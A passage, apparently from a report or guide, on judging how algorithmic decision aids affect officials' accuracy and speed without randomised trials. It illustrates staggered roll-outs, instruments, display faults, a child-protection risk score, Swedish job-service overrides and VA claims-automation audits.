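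Pilots rarely get a follow-up, according to Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, so an old estimate can remain the only one an agency has. Colorado could update part of its result with little new work. It still has the 200 claims, the unaided officers' questions and reviewers who know the task, so it could run a new model on the same claims and ask for new blind comparisons. That would show whether the drafts had improved, but the agency would have to repeat the trial to learn how officers work with them.

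## Evidence when nothing was randomised

Many offices install a tool without running a trial like Colorado's, and by the time anybody asks how it works, every officer has it. The office's records can still be informative if something other than the officers' own choices determined who had the tool, what it displayed or how much time each officer had.

An agency with many offices may introduce a tool in a few of them at a time. Suppose ten offices get it in January and ten more in July. By spring, accuracy has risen from 80% to 83% in the first ten. It has also risen from 80% to 81% in the others, perhaps because of new training everywhere. The estimated effect of the tool is the difference between the two increases, 2 percentage points. Kondylis and Stein used the different start dates of the court chambers in Dakar in the same way.

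This estimate is right only if accuracy would have changed equally in both groups without the tool. That assumption fails if the agency starts with its best-run offices or sends out new guidance with the software. Even an ideal roll-out gives only the tool's total effect, because each office receives the suggestions and the faster pace together.

### Why the roll-out date cannot stand in for time

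Economists call an event an instrument if it changes handling time and affects decisions in no other way. The promotions that cut patent examiners' hours came close to this. The tool's roll-out date does not qualify if the tool also affects decisions in ways other than saving time. In the invented offices, the tool cut handling time by 20 minutes and raised accuracy by 2 points, so an analyst who used the roll-out date as an instrument would attribute the whole gain to the time saved and conclude that each extra minute lowers accuracy by 0.1 points.

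| Effect of 20 extra minutes on accuracy | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the roll-out date | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| True effect with the tool | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| True effect without the tool | +6 | 0 | +10 |

The estimate is wrong in every office because the tool also changes what officers see. Let s be the points the tool's content adds at a fixed pace, and k the points each extra minute adds.

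1. A roll-out changes the screen and the pace together, so accuracy changes by s − 20k.
2. The records show a change of 2 points, so 2 = s − 20k.
3. Many pairs of values fit this equation, however many claims the office examines. Office A has s = 8 and k = 0.3, while Office B has s = 2 and k = 0.
4. The analyst who uses the roll-out date as an instrument assumes that s = 0, meaning that nothing on the screen ever affects a ruling. This gives k = −0.1.
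5. A second equation requires an event that changes the minutes but not the screen, or the screen but not the minutes. If staff sickness takes 10 minutes from each claim and accuracy falls by 3 points, then −3 = −10k. This gives k = 0.3 and s = 8, the values for Office A.

If offices save different amounts of time, a roll-out can supply the second equation, but only if the suggestions help the offices equally. Suppose one office saves 10 minutes and gains 5 points, while another saves 30 minutes and loses 1 point. If s is the same in both, the two equations give s = 8 and k = 0.3. But officers in the second office may save 30 minutes by copying recommendations without checking them. In that case s differs between the offices, and the solution is meaningless.

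### Events that change the screen or the minutes

Ordinary office life produces events of both kinds, but most of them change something else as well.

| Event | Intended source of variation | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| A display fault hides the recommendation | Suggestion | Officers may take longer without it |
| The whole tool goes down | Suggestion | Officers also lose its form-filling, which costs them minutes |
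| A score falls just above or below a cut-off | Suggestion | Overruling the tool may require extra paperwork |
| Colleagues are absent | Time | Different officers decide the claims |
| Claims surge | Time | The mix of claims, for instance if a factory closes and files hundreds of simple layoffs |
| Managers raise the quota | Time | Other reforms may start on the same day |

A display fault isolates the suggestion's effect better than an outage does, because officers keep the tool's clerical help. A cut-off lets the analyst compare nearly identical claims, but the result applies only to claims near the cut-off. A quota change is most useful if it reaches some offices before others.

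### An accidental two-by-two

In Office C, an extra minute helps officers without the tool more than officers with it, so a single value of k cannot describe the office. The office needs to observe what happens when officers lose time, both with and without the suggestions. If a display fault that hides the suggestions sometimes coincides with a staff shortage, the records approximate the two-by-two design.

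Suppose Office C has ten officers and kept its caseload at 80 claims a day when it introduced the tool, so officers still spend an hour on each claim. On 20 of 250 working days, a fault blanks the tool's panel. On 25 days, a third of the officers are ill, and the others get through the 80 claims by spending 40 minutes on each.

| | Fully staffed, 60 minutes | Short-staffed, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
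| Panel visible | 82% right (207 days) | 82% right (23 days) |
| Panel blank | 80% right (18 days) | 70% right (2 days) |

The office can get the same four figures as in a trial only if neither faults nor absences depend on how hard the day's claims are. The absent officers must not be the specialists in disputed dismissals, or accuracy will fall because the remaining officers lack that expertise. The faults must also be unrelated to the shortages. If the server fails mainly on busy days, hardly any claims will combine a blank panel with an unhurried officer.

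The office also has to record how long officers take, because they may work more slowly when the panel is blank. If officers have lost some skill since they got the tool, a comparison with blank-panel days will exaggerate the benefit of introducing it.

Even if all these conditions hold, the two days with both events provide only 160 claims. Detecting a gap between 80% and 70% would take about 290 claims in each cell, and more if claims decided on the same day were affected by the same disruption. The office would need several years of records or data from other offices.

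### A score visible only in the morning

A large county in the western United States had a recurring display fault of this kind. From December 2021, its child-protection teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 in morning sessions but not in afternoon sessions, because of a technical limit in the case system. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study how the score affected decisions.

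They conclude that access to the score made teams less likely to accept low-risk reports for follow-up, and more likely to send accepted reports to a less intrusive assessment instead of a formal investigation. The effects were small and faded over time, even as teams consulted the score more often.

Each session lasted an hour and covered up to four reports, or about 15 minutes each, so the score could do little to change total handling time. Any effect probably came from the suggestion or from how the team divided its attention within those minutes, but Haim and Vaithianathan had no log of the time spent on each report to confirm this.

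Access to the score was also less random than the arrangement suggests. After the tool arrived, morning teams accepted 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both sessions. If the sessions had otherwise been alike, this gap would mean that the score raised acceptance by 11 percentage points, yet most of the researchers' regressions estimate an overall fall. Medical staff also made more of the afternoon reports (18%) than of the morning ones (15%). On quieter days, afternoon teams could receive reports that a morning team had no time to discuss, and these may have been unusual.

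Comparing the gap between morning and afternoon before and after December 2021 would remove any constant difference between the sessions. Haim and Vaithianathan describe this design in their abstract, but they concede in their limitations that it was impossible because unreliable time stamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon sessions in the earlier period. The display fault therefore provides much weaker evidence of the tool's effect than it first seems to.

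Their results also vary with the measure of exposure. They conclude that the score did not raise acceptance of higher-risk reports. But when they compare reports by whether the score was available, instead of whether the team used it, the effect is 8.5 points higher for high-risk reports than for very-low-risk ones.

The colours on the screen allow a cleaner test of the suggestion. The software puts each child's predicted risk into one of five categories, from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just above and just below each of the four cut-offs, where the predicted risk is almost the same but the category differs. They found no effect at most cut-offs. Teams accepted more reports and ordered more formal investigations when the category changed from "high" to "very high", but they accepted fewer reports when it changed from "very low" to "low", the opposite of what a warning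 should do. With four cut-offs and two outcomes, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

The time available for decisions in the county may also have varied, because some days were busier than others. But on busy days the lead supervisor alone decided any reports that the team had not reached, so crossing busy days with morning sessions would confuse the effect of less time with the effect of replacing a team with one person.

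### Swedish officers who overrule the recommendation

At Sweden's Public Employment Service, new jobseekers book a remote meeting without knowing which officer they will get. Software predicts how soon each person will find work and recommends searching independently or joining a programme, such as coaching or training. Officers see the recommendation but not the score behind it. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) analysed 130,705 decisions that 892 officers made about jobseekers who became unemployed in 2022.

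Officers overruled the software in 13.5% of cases, some much more often than others. Because jobseekers met officers almost at random, Rambjer could compare the later employment of people whose officers overruled it more or less often. Compared with never overruling the software, the average rate of overruling lowered the share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. The estimate for 12 months was about half as large, and chance could explain it. People may stop looking for work while they attend a programme, so the six-month loss could overstate the harm, although it shrank only slightly when Rambjer excluded people who were still in one.

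The agency also wants to give programmes to the people least likely to find work on their own. By this standard, only 20% of officers did better than the software would have done if it had sent the same share of people to search independently. But some officers had useful knowledge. Among 502 people whom officers released from coaching because they seemed likely to find work, the employment rate was 6.8 points above the average that Rambjer estimated for all jobseekers without a programme.

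Every officer in the data saw the recommendation, so Rambjer could study how officers responded to it, but not the tool's total effect or what the suggestion added to unaided judgement. The data also don't record how long officers spent on each case, which makes it harder to tell whether those who overrule the software are reading the case more carefully or acting on a hasty impression. An office could give hasty officers more time, but extra time might not help careful officers who misjudge what a programme can do.

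The comparison also assumes that officers affect employment only through the decision to overrule. This is plausible because private contractors do the coaching and a separate unit monitors the job search. But officers help choose the programme, and those who choose well might also overrule more often. Rambjer tested this and found only a small correlation, which could be due to chance.

A rule change during the same year could help isolate the effect of the software's recommendation. Until 7 September 2022, the software recommended a programme to anyone who scored below 0.2 and had been unemployed for up to 250 days. From 8 September, the cut-off began to rise after 180 days of unemployment. For someone with a score just above 0.2 after 200 days, the software would have recommended independent search in August and a programme in late September. An analyst could compare officers' decisions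 for such people before and after the change.

Two features of the system complicate this comparison. An officer who overrules a recommendation for coaching must record a reason, so the new cut-off changed both the advice and the effort needed to disagree with it. Officers can also correct a jobseeker's details and run the software again, which might move some people across the cut-off. The analyst would therefore need to use the score from before any correction.

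### Automated claims for American veterans

Official audits sometimes report both speed and accuracy after an agency automates part of its work. In December 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs began using software that collects blood pressure readings and medication records for veterans who say their hypertension has worsened. Officers receive a summary sheet but must still review all the evidence.

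The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) cites the department's own figures of 61.3 days for a claim under the traditional process and 25.1 days with automation. The auditors sampled 60 of the 183 claims that officers had decided with the tool by September 2022 and found that 16 decisions (27%) were wrong.

The audit cannot establish that the tool made decisions either faster or worse. The auditors did not review a matching sample of traditional claims, so the 27% has no baseline. The 61.3 and 25.1 days measure waiting time, not the time an officer spent on each claim. A department official acknowledged in August 2022 that any improvement in speed could be due to giving some claims priority.

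The department also changed the instructions for officers on the project. A project leader told them that one blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, although the department's manual called for three at a medical examination. Officers told the auditors they would decide a traditional claim differently. The auditors blamed most of the wrong decisions on such guidance. When the department later checked 35 automated claims that officers had decided on a single reading, 27 needed correction.

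The guidance could explain both the speed and the errors, since an officer who accepts one reading can decide without waiting for an examination. To separate the effect of the guidance from that of the software, the department would have had to apply the same rule to claims with and without the summary sheet.

The sheets were also faulty in 28 of the 60 cases. One sheet listed two readings from a veteran's visit to a medical centre but omitted a third from the same day. The officer appears to have relied on the two and wrongly raised the veteran's rating. As with the asylum summary that left out an arrest, the error occurred because the sheet omitted a fact and the officer did not find it in the file.

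The department's own reviewers had judged the sheets 100% accurate, but a contractor later found errors in all 37 it examined. An office that relied on the internal review would have ruled out faulty suggestions as a cause. In December 2025, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation to improve the sheets, so the error rates from 2022 may no longer apply.

The project began in Boise and reached eight of the department's 56 regional offices by December 2022. The department could have compared these offices with the others before and after each start date to estimate the total effect. But 183 claims are far too few to detect a change in accuracy of a few points, and the estimate would have included the effect of the new guidance.

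The department's software decides some claims by veterans' survivors without an officer. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 such decisions from September 2023 to August 2024. At least 8,000 had a legal or procedural fault in the decision or the letter, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence, but the auditors estimated that at least 2% led to improper payments. The software cannot affect these claims by persuading or distracting an officer, but it can affect other claims by freeing officers' time.

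The audit cannot measure that either, because the software grants the claims it can and passes the rest to staff. The department also used a less rigorous checklist for automated decisions, so comparing the two error rates would favour the software.

The sorting alone could mislead a manager in the invented benefits office. Without a tool, officers decide easy claims in 40 minutes each with 90% accuracy, and hard ones in 120 minutes each with 50% accuracy. Of every 100 claims, 75 are easy. If software takes 50 of the easy claims and gets 90% of them right, officers keep 25 easy and 25 hard ones. Their average accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and their average handling time rises from 60 minutes to 80. The software appears 20 percentage points more accurate than the officers, although it decides easy claims no better than they do.
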